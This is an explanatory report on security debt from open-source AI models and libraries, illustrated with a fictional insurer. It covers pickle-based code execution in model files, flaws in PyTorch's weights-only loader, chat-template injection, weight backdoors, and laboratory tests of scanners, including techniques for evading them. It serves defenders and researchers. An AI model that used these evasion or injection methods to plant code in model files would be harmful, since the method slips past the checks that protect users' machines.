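# Security debt from open-source AI models and libraries in enterprise systems

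## Open AI models, libraries and the idea of security debt

Companies that build products on artificial intelligence usually combine their own code with trained models and software libraries that others publish free of charge. This saves a great deal of work, but the company may never have heard of the people who made these components, and any flaw in them becomes the company's problem. Security debt is the resulting buildup of known flaws that nobody has fixed and components that the company trusts but hasn't checked, all of which somebody has to deal with later.

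### The parts of one assistant

Northmoor, a fictional mid-sized insurer, wants an assistant that searches its policy documents and answers questions from staff. The search needs a model that turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An engineer finds one on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site where people share models and datasets). The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and run it on their own machines.

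A downloaded model is a folder of files, each called a model artifact. The folder holds the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer (the rules for cutting text into the units that the model processes), and may also include a prompt template or Python code. To use a saved file, a program must turn it back into objects in memory, which is called deserialization. Python's built-in saving format, pickle, lets a file call functions during this step, so just loading a model can run an attacker's code. The safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, not executable instructions. For pickle files still in circulation, the machine-learning framework PyTorch has a weights-only loader, which restricts the functions a file can call to an approved list.

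Northmoor could also run a model scanner, a tool that inspects model files for signs of dangerous content. A flagged model is one that a scanner has reported as unsafe, though the report may be a false alarm. A malicious model is one whose publisher deliberately put an attack in it. The attack can be code or a weight backdoor, which is a harmful behavior trained into the weights that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

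Next the engineer installs a Python framework for document search from the package index PyPI, a public site that distributes software packages. The framework is now a dependency of the assistant, a package that the assistant needs to run. The framework has dependencies of its own, and the installer automatically fetches several dozen of these transitive dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports 4,664 declared dependencies across 48 open-source projects that together make up an AI system. These led to 11,508 transitive packages and about 392 million lines of code. The collection covers data gathering and training as well as search, so Northmoor would install only a fraction of it, but that is still more code than its staff will ever read.

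Two more programs complete the assistant. A model server keeps the search model in memory and answers requests over the network. A gateway passes each question, with the passages found, to whichever language model writes the answer. Some of those language models are paid services, so the gateway holds Northmoor's access keys. The company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software, holds even more powerful keys.

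Northmoor has kept no record of what it installed. It could have pinned each component, which means fixing it to one exact version, though some ways of pinning are more reliable than others. The publisher can point a label such as "latest" to a different version at any time, and a version number is reliable only if the package index keeps serving the same file under that number. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The company could also have produced a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Staff could then compare the list with the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

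### From technical debt to security debt

The debt metaphor is older than any of these tools. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced it in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large financial application, according to his own list of papers, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. *Security Debt* (Geer and Wysopal, 2013) reprints the passage. Cunningham compared shipping code that is not quite right to borrowing, and wrote that "a little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly". The interest is the time that programmers keep spending on the imperfect code. This idea became known as technical debt.

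Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that such systems are quick and cheap to deploy but expensive to maintain. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but comparable tools for tracing a model's dependence on data were far less common. Teams that adopt a general-purpose package also write a lot of "glue code" to get data into and out of it. This code makes up perhaps 95% of a mature system and ties the team to the package's peculiarities. Northmoor's assistant is almost entirely glue code. However, the paper was about maintenance costs, which arise whether or not anyone attacks the system.

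Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode, had already accounted for attackers in the company's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011). He based the debt on an application's latent vulnerabilities, and the interest rate on the cost of a breach and how keen attackers are to find and use the flaws. He then tried to express the debt in dollars by multiplying the likelihood of a breach by its cost. For a financial firm with 100,000 records, he put the yearly chance of a breach through SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) at 15.5% and the cost at $248 a record, which gave $3,844,000. Wysopal called the reasoning "a little tenuous". He got the 15.5% by multiplying figures from unrelated reports, and the calculation assumes that a breach exposes every record.

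Veracode's current definition is much simpler than the 2011 version. Veracode (2024) counted any flaw left unfixed for more than a year as security debt, and Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) keeps that threshold for known vulnerabilities. The change makes the debt countable, but it excludes undiscovered flaws, which the 2011 version included.

By this measure, 82% of organizations carried security debt in the 2026 report, up from 74% in 2025 and 71% in 2024. Such debt affected 49% of applications, up from 42% a year earlier. Critical debt, meaning old flaws that are severe and highly exploitable, affected 60% of organizations, up from 50%. Third-party code accounted for only 9.3% of all security debt but 65.5% of critical debt. Developers took 243 days to fix half of all flaws, but 358 days to fix half of those in third-party libraries, and about 49% of third-party library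 flaws became debt. Veracode attributes some of the delay to transitive dependencies, since replacing a package deep in the chain can break the library that relies on it.

The numbers come from scans of 1.6 million applications on Veracode's platform, which makes them more reliable than survey answers. However, the companies are not a random sample, and Veracode sells the scanning. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, because the report lists wider testing as one reason organizations are finding more flaws. For Northmoor, the more important limitation is that the scans examine code, running applications and libraries, while the methodology does not mention model files. Such a count would include the framework and its packages but not the downloaded search model.

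### Three problems under one name

Outside Veracode's reports, the term "security debt" is used more loosely. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari, 2025) calls it "not a well-defined concept". At the software-engineering conference PROFES in 2024, Maren Kruke and colleagues proposed a broader definition in which vulnerabilities belong to security debt only to varying degrees. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Debt*, the security company Recorded Future also includes excessive permissions and outdated configurations. For a company that builds on open components, the term covers three problems that call for different responses.

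Suppose that in March a researcher reports a flaw in Northmoor's model server. The flaw gets a CVE entry and the developers release a fix, but in November Northmoor still runs the old version. Those eight months give attackers plenty of time to read the CVE entry too. A known flaw left unfixed is the clearest case of security debt, although Veracode would not count this one as debt until the following March.

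The search model is a component trusted without checks. Nobody at Northmoor knows the account that published it, and nobody looked at the file format before loading it. The model may be safe, but the company does not know, and a count of known vulnerabilities will not include that uncertainty. Such trust is common in public code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how developers use models that a scanner had flagged and found no check of a model's origin in the recurring code patterns. Updating fixes the flaw in the server, but somebody has to examine or replace the search model.

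An attacker could also break into the build pipeline of the gateway's developers and publish a new version that copies every key it can find, even if the previous version was sound. Something close to this happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Such a compromise would not appear in anyone's backlog beforehand, so a company with no old flaws could still install the bad release, and a company that always takes the newest version would get it first. Security debt in the strict sense covers only the unfixed server and the unchecked model, but it affects how much damage the compromise does. If Northmoor has not pinned the gateway's version, its pipeline may fetch the bad release automatically, and without a bill of materials its staff will struggle to identify which products contain it.

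### How well the metaphor fits

The comparison with borrowing works best for the model server. Northmoor knowingly saved time by postponing an update, and the job will probably get harder as the rest of the assistant changes around the old version. Managers understand this without technical training, which Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, counts among the metaphor's main benefits. *Technical Debt Quadrant* (Fowler, 2009) separates deliberate debt from inadvertent debt, and prudent from reckless. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025), based on interviews with 22 software practitioners in ten countries, similarly separates willful security debt, taken on for faster delivery, from debt that comes from lack of awareness or training.

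The comparison with financial debt fits inadvertent debt less well. A borrower knows that a loan exists, who made it and roughly how much is left to pay, but a company may know none of this about a flaw in a package it never chose. Fowler described part of this problem in 2009 when he wrote that a good team often learns only afterwards what its design should have been. He could think of no financial parallel for a careful borrower who takes on debt without noticing. With open components, the party that incurs the debt may also not be the one that has to repay it. Ruohonen and colleagues make this point about Red Hat, a company that sells and maintains open-source software, much of whose debt may originate in the outside projects it distributes. Northmoor is one step further downstream, and whoever published its search model bears no cost if the insurer suffers a breach.

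Attackers further weaken the debt metaphor. Geer and Wysopal compare security debt to a note that an enemy has bought and can call in at the worst possible moment. Ordinary technical debt has no such holder. Fowler could reasonably advise leaving a bad design alone in code that developers rarely touch, because the interest there is close to nothing. The same advice is unsafe for a security flaw, since an attacker can reach code that developers have forgotten. But many flaws may never attract an attacker, and then the debt lapses without repayment, which rarely happens with a loan. The metaphor helps justify setting aside time for repairs, but it is a poor guide to the size of a company's security debt.

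### What speed adds, and what models add

Fast adoption makes all three problems worse. Every new component brings future CVEs, and the backlog grows whenever they arrive faster than staff can deal with them. Checks are the easiest thing to skip under a deadline, and Boufaied and colleagues found that some practitioners put delivery speed ahead of security, though others held to security throughout. Each additional publisher has its own build pipeline and passwords, which give an attacker another way to reach Northmoor. When staff adopt AI tools without telling the security team, a practice Recorded Future calls shadow AI, they add components that no inventory lists.

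It is harder to say how much of the recent growth in debt comes from AI. Veracode suggests that AI-written code contributes, but states that its data do not measure AI's role. Recorded Future is more confident, but it sells security services and relies on Veracode's earlier figures. It also reports that 70% of critical vulnerabilities originate in third-party code. This appears to be a misreading of Veracode's 2025 figure for the third-party share of critical *debt*, which is a much smaller set of flaws.

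Models are harder to check than ordinary packages. A patient programmer can work out what a package does by reading its source code, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model's behavior sits in learned numbers and that inspection alone does not reveal it. A digest is also less informative for a model. It can prove that Northmoor has the same file as everybody else, but not that the model came from the data and procedure its publisher describes, because developers generally cannot repeat a training run and get an identical file.

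Models are also harder to keep track of. A search model has to be used with the index of document vectors it produced. If somebody swaps in a newer model and keeps the old index, no installer will report an error, and the assistant may start returning worse passages. Cesarano and Monperrus call such links undeclared couplings. A model's ancestry is also hard to trace, because developers make new models by adapting or merging old ones, and the records of parentage are incomplete. These points are inferred from how the tools work, and the paper's measurements concern ordinary software. Open weights do have one advantage here, which is that a downloaded copy pinned by digest stays the same, including its flaws, whereas the provider of a paid service can change its model at any time.

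Different kinds of evidence address different questions about these risks. Analysis of file formats can show what a model file can do to the machine that loads it. In laboratory tests, researchers attack scanners and loaders, or train harmful behavior into a model, under conditions they choose. Counts on public hubs indicate how many unsafe models are available, and studies of public source code indicate whether developers use them. Vulnerability records and internet scans cover servers like Northmoor's. Case reports describe how particular compromises unfolded, surveys record what companies say they install and check, and a smaller body of work examines remedies such as signing, inventories and the timing of updates. Much of this material is public, so applying it to a company's private systems requires further inference.

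## Analysis of model file formats: how loading a model can run code

Researchers learn what a model file can do by reading the format's specification and the source code of the programs that load it, and they often build a test file to confirm what they found. One working test file proves that a method of attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often attackers use it. The specification and source code also show what Northmoor's engineer would have to do before an attack in the search model could run.

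### Pickle files as small programs

A pickle file holds instructions, whereas most file formats hold data for a program to interpret. Python runs these instructions on a small virtual machine (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025), which works through them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Many instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather items into a list. Others import a Python function by name or call a function that is already on the stack.

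Suppose somebody makes a pickle file whose only effect is to print the word "hello". It needs five main instructions:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the built-in function `print` | `print` |
| BINUNICODE | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments and puts the result in their place | None |
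| STOP | Returns the top item to the program that loaded the file | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the fourth step, before the loading program receives anything it could inspect. The `print` function returns None, Python's empty value, so None becomes the loaded object. A more useful function would return something like a block of weights, which later instructions could build into the model. The file could also discard the result of the call and then assemble a working model, and the user would notice nothing unusual.

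A pickle file contains the name and arguments of the function to call but not its code, so the function must already exist on the machine that loads the file. This is a weak restriction, because Python's standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands, delete files and open network connections. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module gives an example of a hand-made file that runs a harmless system command. Pickle's instruction set also has no loops or conditions, but a file can call a function that executes Python source text, which can contain both.

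Pickle allows these calls because some objects are hard to save as plain data. A programmer can give a class a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Pickle writes both into the file and calls the function on loading. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor (a block of numbers that models use to store weights) whose saved version names a function that reads the weights from disk. PyTorch rebuilds its own tensors in a similar way. An attacker can use the same mechanism to make Pickle call a different function.

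For this reason, Python's developers can't patch the problem as they would a bug. Removing the calls would break legitimate files that depend on them, and Python guarantees that newer releases can read old pickle files. Blocking only the dangerous functions would require a complete list of them, including every function that can reach a dangerous one indirectly. The documentation instead warns that the module "is not secure" and tells users to load only data they trust. It suggests a cryptographic signature for detecting tampering, but that would not help Northmoor if the model's publisher was the attacker.

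A model file can contain a pickle file without looking like one. PyTorch files usually end in .pt or .pth, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes their current layout as a ZIP archive. One small pickle file in the archive records how the parts of the model fit together, while separate files hold the numbers. Almost all of a large model is therefore plain data, but the pickle file is enough for an attack. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when loaded and downloaded a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model. These files show that attackers have tried this method, but they came from one account and so are little evidence of how common it is.

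Northmoor could examine a suspicious file without loading it. Python's built-in `pickletools` module lists the instructions in a pickle file without running them, so an engineer could see which functions the file would import. Deciding whether those functions are harmless is harder. Kellas and colleagues had to read the source code of flair, a text-processing library, to establish that one popular model made only the calls expected for that library.

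### The weights-only loader

A loader can also limit what a pickle file may call. An example in Python's documentation permits five harmless built-in types and rejects every other name. PyTorch's weights-only loader applies this idea to models. It keeps the pickle format but replaces the standard unpickler, the code that carries out the file's instructions, with a restricted one.

The loader in PyTorch 2.6 (*_weights_only_unpickler.py*) handles an import instruction by looking the name up in a table of approved functions and classes instead of importing it. The table covers PyTorch's tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few simple containers such as sets and ordered dictionaries. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error. The loader checks the table again before calling a function, and it rejects any instruction it does not recognize. The file that prints "hello"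 would fail at the first instruction, as would the files that Rapid7 found. Developers can approve more names, but four modules that give access to the operating system or Python's internals always stay blocked.

For more than two years after the loader appeared in 2022, developers had to enable it explicitly. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, and described the change as a security improvement. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and pointed to a reported attack at ByteDance, in which an intern hid code in the company's own model files. Northmoor should therefore not assume that files from inside the company are safe.

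The new default stopped some older files from loading. PyTorch had long advised developers to save only a model's parameters, but many had saved the whole model object, which the restricted loader rejects. The error message includes instructions for approving the missing names and for switching the restriction off, with the caveat that the latter is only for files from a trusted source. A developer with a deadline may well switch it off. Libraries can also switch it off for their users, and Kellas and colleagues found that flair does. So a recent PyTorch version does not prove that the restricted loader handled a particular file. A company that cannot inspect every program can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which imposes the restriction on every call to `torch.load`, PyTorch's main loading function.

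PyTorch has other loading functions that the variable may not cover. VulDB's *Submit #774681* (2026), a user's report to a vulnerability database, concerns the function that opens PyTorch's newer .pt2 files. According to the report, the function in version 2.10.0 could fall back to ordinary pickle if a setting inside the file enabled this or if restricted loading caused an error. That would let an attacker who writes the file control how the victim's machine loads it.

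The weights-only loader has also had serious flaws. In April 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed that an attacker could run code through `torch.load` even with the weights-only restriction on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

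The attack bypassed the approved list. PyTorch has another format, TorchScript, which stores a model as a program. When `torch.load` recognized a TorchScript archive, it passed the file to a separate loader that did not apply the list. Version 2.6, released almost three months before the disclosure, refuses such archives in weights-only mode, so companies that had updated promptly were already safe. The people at risk included developers on older versions who had followed the security advice and turned on weights-only mode themselves.

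Updating is not always easy. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a developer who could not leave version 2.1.2 had tried to copy ten changes into it and was getting a series of test errors. The reply was that such an old version was not worth repairing, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do. This advice is reasonable for a team that loads only its own files, but Northmoor's search model came from a stranger, and restricted loaders are meant to help in that situation.

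A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory during weights-only loading and might then run code. This time the problem was in the restricted machine. One cause was that the loader applied an instruction for storing dictionary items to other kinds of object as well. In the 2.6 source, the code for adding an item to a list first checks that the target is a list, but the code for dictionary items has no equivalent check. The other cause was a mismatch between the amount of data a file declared and the amount it contained.

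PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes both problems, but a company could easily miss the update. OSV's entry lists the affected package as "pytorch", but PyPI distributes the framework as "torch", so a tool that relied on this entry alone would not match an ordinary installation. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, which tracks the same flaw, lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6.0, which contains the fix for the 2025 flaw.

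The severity scores of the two flaws are a poor guide to which is worse. The 2026 flaw scores 8.8 on an older version of the scale and is rated as requiring user action. The 2025 flaw is rated as requiring no user action, although a person or program still has to load the file.

PyTorch's guidance is not entirely consistent about how far to trust the loader. Its security policy, *SECURITY.md*, calls weights-only loading "secure to our knowledge", while acknowledging that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. The *torch.load* reference page still warns developers never to load data from an untrusted source. After two serious flaws within nine months, the stricter advice seems wiser. PyTorch also acknowledges that the loader does not prevent a file from exhausting the machine's resources, and that a malformed object can load without error and corrupt memory later. Its example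 is a sparse tensor, which stores only selected values and their positions. A malformed one could include positions outside the tensor, though the current version of `torch.load` checks for this.

### What safetensors removes

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A file starts with a plain-text JSON header that lists the name, number type, shape and location of each tensor, and the rest is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes this design as intentionally simple, with a header limited to 100 megabytes. A loader reads the header and then copies the numbers into memory or maps them directly from disk. A tensor could be named "print", but the format has no way to express a request to import or call anything.

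A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, as with any format. Kellas and colleagues regard safetensors as secure partly because independent auditors have examined it. The trade-off is that the format cannot store arbitrary Python objects, so the model's structure has to be described elsewhere.

In April 2026 Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, a neutral body that also hosts PyTorch, without changing the file format. Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. That could eventually reduce the number of new pickle files, but it would not affect existing ones. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version beside it. An old script may still load that version by name.

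Other formats also restrict what a file can contain. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classified 15 formats by whether an attacker can inject code through them. It rated pickle and four related Python formats insecure, and found a smaller risk in four TensorFlow and Keras formats. It rated the other six secure as far as was known at the time, including safetensors, GGUF (a format for running language models efficiently) and ONNX (a format for moving models between frameworks).

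Such ratings depend on what counts as a risk. Kellas and colleagues are more cautious about ONNX. They write that an attacker might abuse the operations in ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel in particular settings, though they knew of no real attacks. A developer can also turn off a format's protection. Zhao and colleagues rate NumPy's array files as secure, but these files can contain pickled objects, which NumPy will load if a developer explicitly allows it.

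Safetensors does not change how a model behaves once it is running. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary weights, so the format preserves it intact. Code can also arrive in the files that accompany the weights. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes weights-only sharing as shifting trust elsewhere, because users still have to get the model's architecture, custom layers, preprocessing steps and dependencies from somebody.

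### Code and settings beside the weights

Suppose Northmoor's engineer chooses the safetensors version and loads it with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. The library includes code for common architectures, but a model with an unusual design may come with its own Python files, and its configuration file specifies which class Transformers should load from them. Transformers uses these files only if the engineer sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. It then downloads and imports them, which runs the publisher's code with all the permissions of the engineer's account. This is what the option is for, so an attacker needs no trick. The sample code on a model's page may include this setting, so an engineer can turn it on by copying a line.

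If Northmoor pins the model's repository to one revision, later changes to that repository cannot affect Northmoor. However, the configuration entry can point to code in a different repository, which must be pinned separately. Otherwise, somebody else can still change the code that loads the weights, even though the weights stay fixed.

PyTorch's hub function downloads models together with their code from public repositories. By default, it used to run code from an unfamiliar repository after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, released in March 2026, the function asks for confirmation first unless the developer has already declared the repository trusted. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Hugging Face's dataset library would also, by default, run a loading script that came with a dataset. Hugging Face removed support for such scripts in 2025.

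Loading a model's configuration file can run an attacker's code even when nobody downloads a Python file. Keras, another machine-learning framework, saves a model in the .keras format as an archive with a configuration file that lists the layers. For each layer, the file gives the name of a Python class and the arguments for creating it, and Keras finds the class and calls it. Pickle files work in a similar way, so the safety of loading a .keras file depends on which names Keras accepts. In CVE-2025-1550, disclosed in early 2025, an attacker could use these entries to call functions unrelated to building a model as soon as the victim loaded the file. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the attack worked even in Keras's safe mode, which is supposed to block unsafe content. Keras's developers fixed the bug in version 3.9. Unlike pickle's calls, it could be fixed because a list of layers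 doesn't need to call arbitrary functions.

Some projects create the same kind of vulnerability in their own code. Hydra, a popular configuration library, has a function that reads the name of a Python class or function from a settings file and calls it. This is convenient for researchers who write their own settings. But if a program uses this function on settings from a downloaded model, running the program calls whatever the model's publisher named.

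Older Keras files can contain executable code. A Lambda layer lets a developer insert any Python function into a model, and HDF5, the format Keras used before .keras, stores the compiled function in the file. Zhao and colleagues trace the danger to `marshal`, the low-level Python format that holds this code. The function can run when Keras rebuilds the model or when the model processes its first input. The attack works only if the user loads the file in a version of Keras that accepts such layers or turns safe mode off. Many harmless models also use Lambda layers, so the presence of one does not prove that a file is malicious.

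TensorFlow models can use custom operators, which are extra operations that a developer writes as separate code. Zhao and colleagues note that the user must load the operator explicitly before the model can run it, so a model file by itself would not be enough for this attack. Other attacks can happen after loading. Digregorio and colleagues cite recent attacks that abuse legitimate framework functions while a model is processing requests, which a test that only loads the file would miss.

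Chat templates are another part of a model that runs after loading. A language model takes a conversation as one continuous text with marks that separate the speakers, and the template describes how to assemble that text. Publishers usually write templates in Jinja, a language designed for generating web pages, which has loops, conditions and expressions. If a program processes a template without restrictions, an expression in it can reach Python's internal objects and from there run system commands. The llama-cpp-python library, which runs GGUF models, had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) until its developers fixed it in 2024. An attack required the user to open a malicious model with the library, and the code ran from the template stored in the GGUF file rather than from the model's weights.

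Transformers processes chat templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to Python's internals. However, whoever writes the template still controls the text that reaches the model and could add a hidden instruction to every conversation. Such an attack would run no system command, so a tool that watches for suspicious activity on the machine would not detect it. Northmoor's search model does not need a chat template, but the company would have to consider this risk if it later ran its own open-weight language model to write the answers.

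## Laboratory tests of model scanners and safe loaders

Northmoor's engineer can scan a pickle file from an unknown source before loading it, or open it with a restricted loader that refuses unapproved calls. Researchers test both defenses on a mix of harmless and malicious models, counting the malicious models each defense misses and the harmless ones it flags or refuses. The tools in common use tend to make few errors of one kind and many of the other.

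### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Most model scanners check the instructions in a pickle file against a list of forbidden functions, without running the file. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, works this way. Since no list of dangerous functions is complete, such a scanner will miss some attacks.

A list of forbidden functions also causes false alarms, because the same function can have good and bad uses. Python's `getattr` function, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but files for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, also call it while rebuilding the model. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe, most of them YOLO variants. All three scanners flagged all 21 models.

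A restricted loader such as PyTorch's weights-only loader tends to reject harmless models, because AI libraries keep adding functions that are not on its permitted list. A longer list would admit more of these models, but it would also give attackers more functions to use.

Some scanners, including Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, combine the two lists and leave the user to judge any function on neither. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that this helps much, because people who keep seeing warnings about harmless models stop reading them, and a dangerous function can have a harmless-sounding name.

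### What the weights-only loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the permitted list would block popular models. They examined the 1,500 most popular repositories in their Hugging Face survey that offered models only as pickle files, and could trace the functions used in 1,426. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model used a function that the weights-only loader refuses by default. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Their models used only 36 refused functions, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

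The proportion of models the loader refuses depends on the sample. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested the loader on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and it refused only 54 (1.8%). The count by Kellas and colleagues also includes any repository with at least one incompatible file, even if most users never load that file.

Users complain when a safe loader blocks a model, which helps explain why libraries such as flair switch the protection off for everyone. Liu and colleagues found that NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models, does the same. People who load models through these libraries have to rely on scanners and their own judgment, often without knowing it.

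### A loading policy for each library

PickleBall, the restricted loader that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single permitted list with one for each library. It relies on each library's source code to show what that library's models need. The user specifies the library and the type of model, and PickleBall finds that type's definition in the code. It records the classes and functions needed to rebuild such a model, then looks up what those classes need, repeating this until it finds nothing new.

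The resulting policy has two lists, one of everything a file may import and a much shorter one of the functions it may call. For the flair library, the policy allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. If a file imports something else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps harmless models load when they contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

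The test set had 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the remaining two were built for the study to evade scanners. A benign model counted as loaded only if it gave the same output as it did with ordinary pickle. The tests also included ModelTracer, which loads a model and watches for a few suspicious actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection.

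| Defense | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, against 62.3% for the weights-only loader, and both stopped every malicious one. The weights-only loader refused every benign model from four libraries and none from the other twelve. Of those refused models, PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 from flair but only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO library, so its overall figure would have been much higher if the sample had included fewer YOLO models. Northmoor would probably have had no trouble with either loader, since both accepted all 90 models from the two text-search libraries.

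PickleBall added about 2.6% to loading time on average, compared with a version of pickle written in Python. The slowdown would be larger in ordinary use, where pickle runs in its faster C version. Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, but five of the 16 libraries first needed manual changes to their source code, roughly 10 to 100 lines in each.

An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, although the authors knew of no such attack. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) notes that if an attacker has tampered with the library PickleBall analyzes, the policy will permit the attacker's functions too.

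### Attacks designed to evade the defenses

Liu and colleagues approached the problem from the attacker's side. They tested PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online service against three classes of evasion:

- **Unusual packaging.** AI frameworks can open pickle content inside various archives and compressed files. Of 22 such routes, 19 got past all four scanners. The authors used an obvious attack in each file, so the scanners failed because they did not read the content properly.
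- **Scanner crashes.** Some malformed files make a scanner stop with an error although the framework still loads them. Seven of nine cases got past all four scanners.
- **Unlisted functions.** The authors found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's service, which did best, missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

These are proportions of techniques, not of attacks in circulation, and they apply to particular scanner versions. Protect AI has since updated its service to address some of the findings, and Keras closed one of the packaging routes. NVIDIA fixed one route in NeMo but postponed work on another because the fix would have made the software unusable.

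Restricted loaders do better than scanners against functions missing from the scanners' forbidden lists, since those functions are usually missing from the loaders' permitted lists as well. Pradhan and colleagues reran 57 samples that use such functions. The weights-only loader stopped all 57, while PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

Pradhan and colleagues then designed attacks that could also defeat allowlists. They inserted attack code into copies of popular models to make 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 for each of three classes of attack, and tested them against five open-source tools. Attacks that subvert a trusted component on the victim's machine succeeded in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 42% for attacks that rely on a PyPI package and 41% for those that rely on an extra file supplied with the model.

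Individual results varied widely around these averages. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling, which uses a strict allowlist, flagged all of them but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign models. ModelTracer caught 2,681 and raised no false alarms. The weights-only loader stopped every model in the two weaker classes but only 39 of the 1,000 in the strongest.

That last result overstates the practical risk. The strongest attack works only if the victim has already installed a package from the attacker, and such a package could usually run harmful code by itself. The other two classes also require the victim to install or download something, and to switch off the weights-only loader. But model pages do often tell users to install packages, and a clean scan could make Northmoor's engineer less suspicious of those instructions. The sample was also less varied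 than its size suggests, because the 1,000 models in each class shared about 20 pieces of attack code.

### Detectors that look beyond function names

Three detectors published in 2026 use other evidence to separate harmless models from malicious ones. SafePickle counts how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file and feeds the proportions to a classifier trained on labeled examples. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and held some out for testing. Their best version of SafePickle correctly classified 87.5% of the malicious test files and 96.9% of the benign ones.

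The detector's reported F1 score is 90.01%, against 62.75% for the best rival. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are real. The comparison appears uneven. The published rates fit a test in which the detector caught 14 of 16 malicious files and flagged 4 of 130 benign ones, which gives an F1 of about 82% for malicious files. Averaging this with the F1 for benign files gives 90.01%, but the rivals' scores seem to cover malicious files only.

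SafePickle did much worse on unfamiliar data. When trained on its own dataset and tested on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. If the test covered all of PickleBall's files, SafePickle would have raised about 100 false alarms and 76 true ones. In the paper's own results, PickleScan had a higher F1 score on these files (86.79%) than SafePickle (81.22%). SafePickle's data is published but its code is not, which makes the results harder to check.

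Digregorio and colleagues run the model and record its system calls, such as those that open a file or contact a server. Loading any model in a given framework should produce much the same calls, so their system treats any call outside an expected set as suspicious. This is another permitted list, but of behavior instead of functions, and it works for several file formats. The team built the list from 600 benign models that they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face.

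The system caught all 31 test exploits, including four based on a flaw that was not yet public. The list was final before any of the exploits was tried. In a separate run on 77,974 files from Hugging Face, the system flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. Nobody inspected the other files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The run also left out 12% of the files collected, because they needed extra packages to run.

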